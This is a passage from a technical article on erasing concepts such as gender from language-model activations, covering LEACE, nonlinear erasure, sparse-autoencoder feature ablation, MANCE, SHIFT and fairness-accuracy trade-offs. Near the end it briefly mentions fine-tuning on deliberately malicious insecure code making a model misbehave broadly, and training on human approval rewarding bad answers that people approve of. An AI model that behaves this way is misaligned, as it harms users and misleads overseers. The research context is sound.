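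A linear probe's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average activation. If men and women have the same average activation, every linear probe therefore gives them the same average score. Individual scores can still vary, but under the usual training penalties, including the logarithmic one, giving everyone the same score does at least as well on average. If the average activations differ, a probe can do better than a constant score by shifting its scores slightly along the difference.

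Both edits in the two-number example meet this condition. Projection moves both group averages to (0, 1), and affine editing moves both to (2, 1). Karvonen and Marks's version may not meet it exactly, because they first divide each number in the difference by how much that number varies, which changes the direction.

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible, measured by average squared distance. Its formula is

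v′ = v − W⁺PW(v − μ)

Here μ is the average activation over everyone. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the part correlated with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling to give the part to subtract.

In the two-number example, this replaces the first number with the best linear guess from the second. Suppose men and women are equally common, so μ = (2, 1), and each extra unit in the second number goes with an extra half unit in the first. The activation (2.8, 1.4) has a second number 0.4 above average, so its first number is set to 0.2 above average, giving (2.2, 1.4). Affine editing would also have removed this 0.2, although it contains no information about gender that a linear probe could use.

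LEACE also has a built-in default, because μ is an average over everyone in the collection and so depends on who they are. If 70% of the people were men, the first number of μ would be 2.4 instead of 2. The later layers described above would then give "attorney" a probability of 0.76 instead of 0.5 for a person whose duties fit both jobs equally well and whose second number is average.

Belrose and colleagues applied the method to the biographies, erasing gender from BERT's final layer before a linear classifier predicted each person's occupation. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between men and women in the share whose occupation the classifier got right fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they refitted the classifier to the edited activations, accuracy rose to 78.1% and the gap to 0.158.

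This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the averages over all men and all women. The gap compares men and women within the same occupation, whose averages can still differ. A developer could instead require equal averages within each occupation, but someone has to choose between the two requirements. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a yes-or-no cue and a yes-or-no label are associated, no edit can meet both requirements and still let a linear classifier distinguish the labels. In the 95% collection, for example, anything that separates attorneys from paralegals also separates men from women on average.

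He and colleagues also stress that the guarantee holds only for the data used to calculate the edit. The edit is designed to make a linear probe fail on those biographies, so the probe's failure there is no evidence about new ones.

### Choosing the layers

An edit at one layer may not last, because later layers can reconstruct the concept from the information that remains. To address this, Belrose and colleagues use *concept scrubbing*: they edit the first layer's activations, pass them to the second layer, calculate a new edit there, and repeat this through the last layer. Calculating all the edits from the unedited model would work less well, because each edit changes what the next layer receives.

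They tested scrubbing on parts of speech, such as noun and verb, in several language models. Scrubbing raised the prediction error of Meta's LLaMA 7B from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing randomly chosen directions left it at 0.69. An older method that does not allow for correlations between the model's internal numbers raised the error to 3.24. Some of that increase came from *collateral damage*, the loss of other information, so a researcher using only the older method would have overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

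Experiments that edited one layer of BERT at a time show how hard it is to choose which layer to edit. When LEACE was used to erase part-of-speech information, the effect was largest at layer 11. With the method from *Null It Out*, which removed 360 dimensions where LEACE removed 17, the effect was largest at layer 6. Linear probes detected parts of speech best in earlier layers, so the layer where a concept is easiest to detect may not be the one where the model uses it most. Karvonen and Marks avoid the choice by editing every layer at every word.

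### Erasing what nonlinear probes can read

Groups can have the same average and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose that after an edit the first number is 2 for every woman, 1 for half the men and 3 for the other half. Both groups average 2, so a linear probe trained in the usual way does no better than giving the same answer every time. But a nonlinear probe can identify every man by learning that any value except 2 means a man. The later layers of a language model are also nonlinear, so they may be able to use the same pattern.

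Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, try to remove this information as well. They train two small networks together. An encoder turns each activation into a code of 512 numbers, and a decoder has to rebuild the activation from the code and the person's gender. Training minimizes

rebuilding error + λ × dependence between code and gender

where λ is a weight that the developer chooses (unrelated to the λ in the log-odds). The dependence measure is zero only when the code carries no information about gender, linear or nonlinear. Because the decoder receives the gender separately, the encoder can leave it out of the code without making the activation harder to rebuild.

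Simai and colleagues prove that if the decoder rebuilds activations perfectly and the code is independent of gender, the code contains everything in the activation except gender. The proof assumes that gender is independent of all the other content, which is false for the biographies because the men and women in them have different occupations. Training also doesn't guarantee that a real network will achieve both perfect reconstruction and a code independent of gender, so evidence that the method is useful has to come from experiments.

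After the new method edited BERT's activations for the biographies, a nonlinear probe recovered gender about 56% of the time, compared with 53.7% for always guessing the larger group. Another classifier still identified the occupation 74% of the time, compared with 61% for the best earlier method at a similar level of gender recovery. On LLaMA's activations, occupation accuracy with the new method was higher, at about 81%, but so was gender recovery, at 63%.

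Simai and colleagues then tried to recover the erased concept from the codes with other kinds of probe. They also used two collections of tweets in which the concept to erase was whether the writer used African American English. The table gives the percentage of the probes' predictions about the erased concept that were correct.

| Probe | Gender in biographies | Dialect, first tweet collection | Dialect, second tweet collection |
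|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the larger group | 53.7 | 50.1 | 63.1 |
| Neural network with four layers | 55.6 | 52.9 | 64.1 |
| Support vector machine | 54.3 | 56.0 | 63.8 |
| Nearest neighbors | 56.8 | 57.3 | 62.4 |

*Leakage* is how far a new probe scores above guessing. In the first tweet collection, it was 2.8 points with the neural network and 7.2 with nearest neighbors, which looks up the most similar examples. An auditor who tried only the neural network would have missed more than half of the leakage. Simai and colleagues report the best of five training runs for each method, so a typical run probably leaks somewhat more.

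They also tested for dependence between code and dialect without a probe, on 20 separate samples of tweets. With 1,000 tweets per sample, the test found none. With 5,000, it found dependence in 13 samples from the first collection and 10 from the second, so small samples can make the erasure look complete when it is not.

The method is easiest to use when a developer trains a new classifier on the codes. To return the result to the original language model, the developer has to run the decoder, which needs a gender as input. Someone must then decide whether to decode everyone as a man, everyone as a woman or in some other way, and the choice may change the model's answers. Reconstruction errors can also accumulate. In a test on toxic language, Simai and colleagues replaced a model's internal state at every step of writing, and the text became unusable. The method worked when they kept the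 original state and added only the difference between its toxic and non-toxic decodings.

### Switching off named features

A *sparse autoencoder* breaks a model's activations into many components, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. It is trained on those activations without concept labels, so people or software have to work out afterward what each feature responds to. For example, it might break (2.8, 1.4) into a baseline of (2, 1), plus 0.8 of a "man" feature with direction (1, 0) and 0.4 of a "legal work" feature with direction (0, 1). Switching off the "man" feature then gives (2, 1.4). Affine editing gave the same result in the earlier example, but here the developer chooses from a list of features instead of supplying two groups of texts.

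In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) tested whether this method could remove stereotypes about professions while keeping a model's ability to recognize race and gender from names. They gave Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight model from Google, lists of eight words and told it to choose a label for each word. The words came from a set of 400 names or a set of 41 professions, such as nurse and engineer. The model had to label names by race or gender, and professions by race, gender or level of education.

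They then picked 100 features per layer in different ways. *Attribution* ranks features by their estimated effect on the answer:

effect = log P(answer with the feature on) − log P(answer with the feature off)

*Correlation* ranks features by how closely their activity follows a demographic label, whether or not they affect the answer. Shan and Mueller also tried the features on both the correlation and attribution lists, and those only on the attribution list.

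To measure bias, they compared how often the model gave a profession each label, P, with a reference distribution, R:

bias = sum over labels of P × log(P/R)

The result is zero when P and R match. For race, R assigns one quarter to each of the four labels, so a profession that always receives the same label scores 2. The next table shows the average scores. The two race columns use features found in the task of recognizing race from names, and the education column uses features found in the education task.

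| Features switched off | Race recognized from names | Race bias in professions | Education bias in professions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 0.910 | 1.692 |
| Attribution | 92.9% | 0.599 | 2.969 |
| Correlation | 95.2% | 1.125 | 1.172 |
| On both lists | 95.1% | 1.784 | 1.600 |
| Attribution only | 93.1% | 0.615 | 2.872 |

Switching off the features picked by attribution cut race bias by 34.2% and name recognition by 2.1% of its original level. Switching off the features on both lists preserved name recognition but raised race bias by over 95%, almost to the maximum. Testing name recognition alone would not have revealed that, for most professions, the model now chose the same race nearly every time.

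For gender, the attribution edit reduced bias by 6.1% and slightly improved name recognition. But in the education task, it increased bias by 75.5%, while the correlation edit reduced it by 30.7%. After the attribution edit, the model answered "Bachelor" for almost everything. For teachers, its answers went from 75% bachelor's and 25% master's to all bachelor's.

Shan and Mueller conclude that different kinds of bias need different edits. Even for racial bias alone, the effect of attribution varied by profession. It reduced the bias score by 1.27 for engineers and 0.99 for developers, but raised it by 0.36 for janitors and 0.26 for carpenters.

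The results also depended on the answer format. When the model had to write the label before the word instead of after it, every race edit reduced name recognition and increased race bias. Gender edits did better in a separate test of 720 sentences, where the model had to work out whom a pronoun referred to. All four ways of picking features gave similar gains on the 240 sentences that went against occupational stereotypes, raising accuracy from 69.6% to between 78.3% and 79.6%.

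A feature's description is an uncertain guide to what it does. According to descriptions based on the texts that activated them, five of the most influential features responded to dates and numbers, technical terms and computer code. None of these descriptions relates to race or gender, so someone choosing features by description would probably have passed over all five. Shan and Mueller suggest that the model associates formal and technical language with competence, and competence with certain groups. But the prompts also required a rigid layout of words, dashes and line breaks, so some of these features may simply help the model produce the list. The results differed when the layout was reversed, which fits this explanation.

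### What an unbiased answer would be

Shan and Mueller use a uniform reference for race and gender, so an unbiased model would call a sheriff female half the time and Hispanic a quarter of the time. For education, they take the reference from US labor statistics, because educational requirements "legitimately vary across occupations".

A uniform reference assumes that a model should infer nothing about a person's race or gender from their profession. It does not match the workforce, where most nurses are women, or the population, where the four racial groups differ greatly in size. If the reference for gender also came from labor statistics, a model that usually labeled nurses female could count as accurate. A uniform reference makes sense for a hiring tool, but not for estimating how many of the nurses in an archive were women.

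With the education reference, by contrast, the present distribution counts as correct. But the labor statistics record the education workers have, which may differ from what their jobs require. If employers demand degrees the work does not need, or some groups have had less access to college, the resulting distribution still counts as correct.

The percentages for the three kinds of bias are not directly comparable, because the two references differ in which behavior scores well. A model that chose labels at random would score perfectly on race and gender but badly on education. The failure on education is still real, since always answering "Bachelor" would score badly against a uniform reference too. Answers can also get worse while the education score falls. After the correlation edit, the model gave lawyers a doctoral degree 43% of the time, down from 100%, and a bachelor's 29% of the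 time, although US lawyers normally need a professional law degree.

A sensible person asked for the race of "engineer" might decline to answer. The prompt did not offer this option, and Shan and Mueller filtered out answers such as "Unknown". Their measure therefore cannot count it as an improvement when an edit makes the model stop guessing.

### Which abilities have to survive

To check whether an edit has damaged a model, a developer needs a list of abilities the model should keep. Karvonen and Marks used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. Scores fell by less than half a point in two models, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points in two versions of Gemma-3. But MMLU scores are weak evidence of whether a model can still translate "she" correctly or keep track of two people in a story. If the edit stays on for every task, the developer has to test those abilities separately.

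Shan and Mueller also used another language model to check how natural the edited model's output was, by measuring perplexity, or how unexpected a text is. The attribution edits raised perplexity by 30% on average. The increase was 3.4% for the edit that cut race bias by 34.2%, but 70.5% for the attribution edit based on gender and professions.

The list also depends on which tasks the ban is meant to cover. Shan and Mueller consider recognizing race from a name a legitimate ability, so they treat the fall from 94.9% to 92.9% as a loss. An employer who does not want a screening model to infer applicants' race from their names would welcome the same fall and probably want a much larger one.

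## Why does erasing a cue damage what is correlated with it?

The two-number example in the last section was unusually easy because men and women differed on average only in the number for gender. In real biographies, their jobs differ too. Suppose the first number, x, still represents gender, and the second, y, represents job content, with higher values for work more typical of attorneys. If men are more often attorneys than women are, the average activation might be (3, 2) for men and (1, 1) for women.

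The difference between the averages is now (2, 1), a slanted direction that mixes gender with job content. Projecting it out subtracts (2x + y)/5 times (2, 1) from every activation, so the job number becomes

y′ = y − (2x + y)/5 = 0.8y − 0.4x

A man and a woman with the same duties might both have a y of 1.5, while x is 3 for him and 1 for her. If the later layers used only the job number, they treated the two people identically before the edit. After the edit, his job number is 0 and hers is 0.8, so the same layers rate her as more likely to be an attorney, and the model now relies on gender when it didn't before.

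Affine editing doesn't help, because it adds the same constant to both people's job numbers and leaves the gap of 0.8 in place. Other linear methods can't avoid the problem either, because an edit that defeats every linear probe has to give men and women the same average, and the only combinations of x and y that do this are multiples of y − x/2. In this collection the men average one more unit of job content than the women, and the edit cancels that difference by lowering each man's job number because he is a man.

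Erasing the direction (1, 0) would not change the job number. But the men's average job number would still be 2 and the women's 1, so a probe could predict gender from job content. The developer has to choose between preserving job content and removing every linear trace of gender.

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) tried to limit the damage in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*. Their edit erases the same direction as LEACE but preserves the covariance between the activations and a chosen label, such as occupation. They also prove that preserving this covariance makes no difference if the developer then fits a new linear classifier without penalizing large weights, because all edits that erase the same direction lead to the same predictions. In the example, every such edit keeps only y − x/2, and the edits differ in how they spread it over the two numbers.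 The method can still help when the later layers stay fixed, as they usually do in a language model, but someone has to choose the task to protect.

### Probes that learn the job as well as the gender

A probe trained to recognize gender can also find a slanted direction, so the problem isn't limited to comparing crude averages. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this can happen even in very favorable conditions. They assume that some numbers in the activation depend only on the concept and the rest only on the task, and that the concept's numbers are enough for a linear probe to classify every training example correctly. They also assume that the concept and the task are correlated, in the sense that the task's numbers also separate the concept's two groups for the examples closest to the boundary of the ideal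 probe, which uses only the concept's numbers.

Under these assumptions, a probe gives some weight to the task's numbers if training maximizes its *margin*, the distance from its boundary to the nearest example. Suppose the man and woman who are hardest to tell apart are at (3, 2) and (1, 1), where the first coordinate represents gender and the second represents the task. A boundary based on gender alone can have a margin of at most 1, while a slanted boundary that uses both coordinates can have a margin of 1.12. Both boundaries classify everyone correctly, but training selects the slanted one because its margin is larger.

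*Null It Out* trains a probe, projects out the direction the probe uses, and repeats. Kumar and colleagues prove that if the first probe uses both kinds of numbers, the projection can mix them, as in the example, and later projections cannot separate them again. They also prove that if the probe happens to use only the task's numbers, the projection removes job content and leaves gender untouched. Further steps keep shrinking the activation and can eventually destroy everything in it.

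A related approach, *adversarial training*, has the same weakness. The developer trains a network and a probe together and rewards the network when the probe fails. Kumar and colleagues show that a network that still uses gender can keep the probe's accuracy as low as a network that doesn't, while achieving a wider margin on its main task. Training may therefore produce a network that uses gender.

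Kumar and colleagues began with classifiers that did not use the concept, because every training example had the same value of it. A good erasure method should leave such a clean classifier unchanged. One task was to recognize contradictions between sentences, with negation words as the concept to erase. Two used tweets, with the author's gender or race as the concept. The last was an artificial task with sentence length as the concept. Kumar and colleagues also varied how often the concept and the label agreed, from 50% (no correlation) upward.

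Repeated projection reduced the clean contradiction classifier to random guessing at every level of agreement except 50%. With correlated data, the tweet classifiers ended below 60% accuracy. Stopping the projection as soon as accuracy starts to fall can increase a classifier's reliance on the cue. In the artificial task with 80% agreement, changing the sentence length at that point shifted the predicted probability by about 25%, more than before any erasure. Adversarial training reduced but did not eliminate reliance on negation words, and it made no significant difference in the other three tasks.

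In the last section's parts-of-speech experiments, collateral damage exaggerated how much a model relied on a concept. Here, the clean classifiers had never used the concept but still lost accuracy when it was erased, so collateral damage can also make a model appear to rely on a concept it doesn't use.

The proofs cover only linear classifiers on top of fixed activations, and the experiments test older methods. LEACE avoids the gradual destruction because it needs no trained probe and removes only one direction for a yes-or-no concept. But for the biographies, that direction is still slanted toward features correlated with the concept.

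### What zero information requires

Part of the difficulty comes from trying to remove all information about a concept. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows this with an invented language model that produces only two verb forms, "goes" 70% of the time and "walk" 30% of the time. One axis of its activations represents grammatical number, singular or plural, and the other represents which verb comes next.

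Setting the number axis to zero is the correct way to erase number here, but it leaves the verb axis intact. Because "go" occurs only in the singular in this example and "walk" only in the plural, the verb reveals the number. By Guerner and colleagues' measure, the verb axis still contains 0.88 bits of information about number, as much as there was before the edit. The only projection that reduces this to zero erases both axes. A test that requires zero information therefore rejects the correct edit and accepts one that erases the verb as well.

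They fix this by changing the data on which they measure information. They pair the number component of one activation with the verb component of another, chosen independently. This produces equivalents of "walks" and "go", which the model never used. In the shuffled data, the number can no longer be predicted from the verb, so erasing the number axis alone scores zero. The method resembles counterfactual examples but applies to activations instead of texts. It also tests whether the concept's own component is still there, rather than whether anyone can still guess the concept.

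For a developer who insists that nobody should be able to guess, *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an upper limit on what can survive. If the erasure is perfect, the edited activation retains at most

H(X | A)

bits of information about the original. Here X is the original activation, A is the concept, and H(X | A) is the uncertainty that remains about X once A is known. Imagine activations that record only gender and occupation, in the 95% collection of attorneys and paralegals. Occupation alone amounts to one bit. Once gender is known, only 0.29 bits of uncertainty remain, so perfect erasure of gender destroys at least 71% of the information about occupation. A real activation also contains a great deal that has little to do with gender, and most of that could survive.

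The damage also grows with the correlation. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that their nonlinear method cannot both erase a concept and keep all the other content when the two are entangled, but in a simulation a small dependence caused only a small loss. Image generators have the same problem with related objects. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen methods for making a generator forget a concept such as "horse", and none both removed it thoroughly and preserved related concepts such as "donkey".

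### The errors that equal rates require

If an activation contains no information about group membership, any classifier that uses it has to give positive answers to the same share of each group. Fairness researchers call this *demographic parity*. It has a cost in accuracy when the groups have different *base rates*, meaning the share of each group whose correct label is positive. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that under demographic parity

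error rate in group A + error rate in group B ≥ difference between the base rates

If 60% of a group should get a positive answer and the model gives one to 40%, it must be wrong about at least 20% of the group, because each mistake changes the number of positive answers by only one. A group's error rate is therefore at least the gap between its base rate and its rate of positive answers. If two groups have the same rate of positive answers, their gaps must add up to at least the difference between their base rates, and so must their error rates.

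Suppose an employer wants to identify qualified applicants, and 60% of group A and 20% of group B are qualified. The table shows the fewest possible mistakes with 100 applicants in each group.

| Share selected in both groups | Mistakes in group A | Mistakes in group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 40% | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 60% | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 80% | 20 | 60 | 80 |

There are always at least 40 errors in total, so at least one group has an error rate of 20% or more. The selection rate determines which group the errors affect and what kind they are. Selecting 20% means rejecting 40 qualified people in group A, while selecting 60% means accepting 40 unqualified people in group B.

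Overall accuracy can hide all this. If group A makes up 90% of the applicants and the employer selects 60% of each group, the model could be right about 96% of all applicants and still be wrong about 40% of group B.

Allowing some difference between the selection rates lowers the minimum sum of the error rates by the same amount. If the model selects 50% of group A and 30% of group B, the error rates must add up to at least 20 points instead of 40.

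Zhao and Gordon tested adversarial training on the 1994 census records that Cherepanova and colleagues later used for their prompts. In this data, 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women earned at least $50,000, so under exact parity the error rates for men and women must add up to at least 19.7 points. An ordinary network's error rates already added up to 27.5 points, and its rates of positive answers for the two groups differed by 18.9 points. Moderately strong adversarial training cut that difference to 3.2 points and raised the summed error only to 29.5. Making the adversarial term ten times stronger reduced the difference only to 2.8 points but raised the summed error to 36.0, a much larger increase than the theorem requires.

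The theorem limits the accuracy of a model that must answer "attorney" at the same rate for men and women, but a model can ignore gender without meeting that condition. The duties-only model from the opening section never uses gender and classifies 85% of the men and 85% of the women correctly in the 95% collection. Because most of the men are attorneys, it answers "attorney" for 81.5% of the men and 18.5% of the women. Equal rates would require the error rates for men and women to add up to at least 90 points, which limits accuracy to 55%. A developer who wants the same answer for Peter and Petra can therefore keep 85% accuracy, but not if the activations must also contain no information about gender.

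Other fairness goals have no such minimum. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) points out that a perfect predictor meets the goal of equal error rates even when base rates differ between groups.

### Errors by whose labels?

In Zhao and Gordon's theorem, an error is any disagreement with the recorded label, even if the label is wrong. In the hiring example, suppose that 60% of group B were qualified, but past recruiters rejected two-thirds of these qualified candidates and recorded them as unqualified. A model that correctly selects 60% of both groups then makes 40 "errors" in group B, each of which is a good decision to select a qualified candidate.

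*Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) criticizes researchers for examining fairness closely while taking accuracy for granted. Its example is redlining in the United States, in which lenders denied loans to qualified Black applicants. A model that matches such decisions is accurate only in the sense that it repeats them. In *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) prove that a classifier can show a trade-off on a biased dataset and none on suitable ideal data. They show that such ideal data exist, but not that the data describe the real world in any particular case.

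*ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) checked one case with an unusual dataset that has both the real school results of 856 students and other people's predictions of those results, which are more biased. It trained models on the predictions, using various methods to make the models fairer. Gains in fairness reduced accuracy when the models were tested against the predictions, but fairness and accuracy improved together when they were tested against the real results.

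If a disease really is more common in one group, giving both groups the same rate of positive diagnoses means missing real cases or treating healthy people. A developer can use the bound to work out how much a ban on unequal rates will reduce agreement with the labels. Whether the ban is right depends on how the labels were produced, how the errors affect people and what the ban is for.

### Erasing more while damaging less

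The theorems leave open how close a practical method can come to the limits. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) made the most extensive recent attempt in *MANCE*, measuring leakage and collateral damage separately in 119 settings. In 39 of these, they erased gender, sycophancy or safety from the activations of 13 language models. In the other 80, they erased 40 facial attributes from an image model's activations and checked the damage to two different sets of other attributes.

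MANCE is based on the idea that activations from real inputs occupy only a small part of the available space, and that an edit is more likely to damage other information if it pushes an activation out of that part. The method trains a nonlinear probe to recognize the concept and calculates which small change to each activation would most affect the probe's output. It then finds the most similar unedited activations and the main directions in which they vary. It keeps only the part of the change that lies along those directions and limits the movement to a tenth of the average distance to these neighbors. It repeats this for 60 rounds and retrains the probe every eight rounds, since a new probe may find traces that the old one missed.

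A stronger version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE, then removes the two directions in which the groups' spreads differ most. This deals with patterns like the one in the last section, where men and women had the same average but a nonlinear probe could still tell them apart.

To measure collateral damage, Avitan and colleagues chose *controls*, other concepts that should still be detectable in the activations after erasure. When they erased gender, the control was profession. They compared methods under a fixed limit on how far control accuracy could fall. The table gives their language results with a limit of 3 percentage points. For each method, leakage is measured with a new nonlinear probe and averaged over the settings in which the method stayed within the limit.

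| Method | Settings within the limit | Average leakage, in points |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 39 of 39 | 18.6 |
| Repeated projection, as in *Null It Out* | 39 of 39 | 13.8 |
| MANCE++ without the restriction to neighbors | 30 of 39 | 9.8 |
| MANCE++ | 37 of 39 | 0.0 |

LEACE's leakage is consistent with its theorem, which covers only linear probes. The third row suggests that staying near real activations matters. However, that version also used one step size for every activation, while MANCE++ adapts the step to each one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of direction.

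There is reason to think the true leakage of MANCE++ is above zero. Avitan and colleagues chose the best round for each setting using the same test results they report, which favors methods with many rounds over a single edit like LEACE. They also measured leakage with a smaller probe than the one that guided the erasure, and Simai and colleagues found that a different kind of probe can reveal much more leakage.

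With a limit of 5 points, probe accuracy for gender fell to 53.9%, the same as guessing, while accuracy for profession fell by only 1.4 points on average. This is particularly surprising because a probe that can still predict most people's professions should also predict gender better than chance, for example by predicting that a nurse is a woman. It would fail only if its errors about profession happened to cancel the correlation between profession and gender. A stronger probe might therefore find some gender information.

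The image results depend heavily on which attributes serve as controls. For each attribute, Avitan and colleagues used as controls either the five other attributes least correlated with it or the five most correlated. For "male", the strongly correlated controls included lipstick, heavy makeup and the absence of a beard, and the weakly correlated ones included narrow eyes and pale skin. The table shows how many of the 40 attributes MANCE++ could erase within each limit, and the average leakage for those attributes.

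| Largest allowed fall in control accuracy | Weakly correlated controls: attributes | Leakage | Strongly correlated controls: attributes | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 39 | 0.7 | 19 | 0.5 |
| 3 points | 40 | 0.0 | 34 | 2.6 |
| 5 points | 40 | 0.0 | 38 | 2.5 |
| 10 points | 40 | 0.0 | 40 | 1.7 |

The low leakage of 0.5 in the first row is an average over only the 19 attributes that were easiest to erase without damage. With a limit of 3 points, MANCE++ could erase every attribute when the controls had little to do with it. When they were closely related, it could not erase six of the attributes and left more leakage in the rest. The theorems predict this pattern.

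### Damage that nobody listed

Testing an ability requires examples with the right answers, so an ability that nobody thought of goes untested. Avitan and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover only the controls they listed, not everything in the activation. When they erase gender, profession is the only control, so they do not test whether the activations still distinguish a women's bar association from any other, or a text about childbirth from one about surgery.

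Comparing the activations before and after an edit doesn't show how much damage the edit did. LEACE keeps its change to the activations as small as possible, but even a small change can remove something important. A large change can be harmless if later layers don't use what changed.

An average over several controls can also hide damage to one of them. In the image tests, control accuracy is the mean for five attributes, so a 3-point limit on its drop would allow accuracy for one attribute to fall by 15 points if the other four stayed the same.

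Choosing the controls also requires a judgment about what the ban should cover. Avitan and colleagues interpret the difference in results between their two sets of controls as a measure of how far a method mistakenly suppresses everything correlated with a concept, rather than the concept alone. But some bans are meant to cover correlated features too. An employer who regards lipstick as a proxy for sex would welcome an erasure of "male" that also made a hiring tool worse at recognizing lipstick.

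## Can any channel work when the cue and the label always coincide?

In the 95% collection, the few female attorneys and male paralegals are the only evidence that gender doesn't determine occupation. Suppose someone removes them, so that every attorney is a man and every paralegal is a woman. Suppose also, for now, that a person's duties always identify the occupation. A model could then learn either of two rules.

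| Biography | In the training data? | Answer from gender | Answer from duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man with an attorney's duties | Yes | Attorney | Attorney |
| Woman with a paralegal's duties | Yes | Paralegal | Paralegal |
| Woman with an attorney's duties | No | Paralegal | Attorney |
| Man with a paralegal's duties | No | Attorney | Paralegal |

The duties rule and the gender rule give different answers only for people who aren't in the training data, so both are right about every training example. This is the best case for the duties rule. If duties indicate the right occupation only 85% of the time, the duties rule makes mistakes in training and the gender rule makes none.

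Many remedies for partial correlation give extra weight to the exceptions. Ye and colleagues describe one that sorts examples into groups by label and cue, then trains the model to do as well as possible on the group where it performs worst. When the cue and the label always coincide, two of the four groups contain no biographies to weight, and both rules are perfect on the other two.

Averaging over edited copies loses its guarantee too, because the proof by Matton and colleagues requires every value of the cue to occur with every label. Without that, the gender term λ becomes infinite. For duties that both occupations share, a model that has learned the population perfectly gives "attorney" a probability of 1 for the male copy and 0 for the female copy. The plain average is always 0.5, however strongly the duties favor one job. For duties that only attorneys have, the training data include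 no female examples, so they don't determine the model's prediction for the female copy.

Erasing a direction calculated from these biographies doesn't help either, since the men and the attorneys are the same people. Anything that separates the two rules has to come from a person or from what the model learned earlier.

### Which way a tie falls

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) made gender and profession coincide by using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. They trained a linear classifier for profession on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small open language model, and tested it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Its answers matched the person's profession 61.9% of the time and the person's gender (professor for men, nurse for women) 87.4% of the time.

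For a female professor or a male nurse, any answer matches either the profession or the gender, but not both. Those two figures therefore imply that the classifier was right for about 99% of the people who fit the training pattern and followed gender for about 75% of those who didn't.

Other models can rely more on profession than on gender. According to Ye and colleagues, training tends to favor the simplest of several rules that fit equally well, but what counts as simple depends partly on the model. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, repeated the professor and nurse test with Gemma-2-2B, a larger model from Google. The classifier's answers matched profession 86% of the time and gender 64%. When they trained it with larger batches, its answers matched gender less than 55% of the time. Yet Yin, Wei and colleagues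 (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, also used Gemma-2-2B with a training set that tied profession to gender, and their classifier got only 69.6% of professions right overall and 4.1% in its worst group. A developer who hopes a classifier will learn the intended cue is therefore depending on details such as batch size.

Someone collecting examples for *fine-tuning*, the further training of an existing model, can also tie a cue to a label by accident. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) analyzes a collection of code with hidden security flaws. A language model wrote all of it after being told to imitate someone concealing malicious intent, so the flaws and the malicious character always occur together. Fine-tuning on this code can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, while fine-tuning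 on insecure code with an educational purpose doesn't have this effect.

### How many counterexamples break the tie

Strictly speaking, one counterexample is enough. If duties always identify the occupation, a single female attorney makes the gender rule wrong and leaves the duties rule with no errors. But a network might memorize that biography and keep using gender for everyone else. And if some people's duties don't clearly identify their occupation, gender still improves the predictions. The table applies the formula for λ to a collection with 1,000 biographies per occupation.

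| Exceptions in each occupation | Factor by which being a man multiplies the odds of "attorney" |
|---|---|
| 0 | Unlimited |
| 1 | 999 |
| 10 | 99 |
| 50 | 19 |
| 250 | 3 |
| 500 | 1 |

Reweighting would balance the data only if it multiplied each exception's weight by this same factor. With 50 exceptions, each must count 19 times. With only one, that woman's biography must count as much as 999 men's, and the model may learn details peculiar to her instead of what attorneys do.

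Matton and colleagues' 95% training set was this size, and their models still relied heavily on gender despite its 50 exceptions per occupation. The 500 exceptions per occupation in their balanced set largely prevented this. The number needed between 50 and 500 depends on how clearly the duties indicate the occupation and how the model learns, so 50 is not a general threshold.

When the cue and the label always coincide in the training data, someone has to find or write every counterexample. This is easy for gender in biographies, because a language model can change the gender in a thousand of them, for example by replacing Peter with Petra. It is much harder when nobody can label the counterexamples correctly. Marks and colleagues give the example of training a model on human approval, where the answers people approve of and the answers that are actually good may coincide in all the training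 data. The useful counterexample is a bad answer that people approve of, but the people labeling the data would mark it as good.

### Choosing features by hand

Marks and colleagues' method for breaking ties, SHIFT, needs no counterexamples. They used sparse autoencoders to split Pythia's activations into features, estimated how much each feature affected the classifier's accuracy on the tied data, and found 67 influential ones. For each of these, they read the passages that activated it most strongly and looked at which words the model became more or less likely to produce without it. They switched off the 55 features they judged irrelevant to profession, then refitted the linear classifier on the same tied biographies with those features still off.

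The table gives percentages from the balanced test. The last column is accuracy on profession for whichever of the four groups did worst.

| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on tied data | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| With 55 features switched off | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| Refitted on the same tied data | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data, for comparison | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

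The refitted classifier did about as well on profession as one trained on balanced data, though its labeled data included no male nurses or female professors. The missing information probably came from the autoencoders, which were trained on about two billion words and word pieces of general text. Nursing and being female don't always go together in that text, so they can end up as separate features. With most of the gender features turned off, the classifier could learn little except profession from biographies in which gender and profession always coincided.

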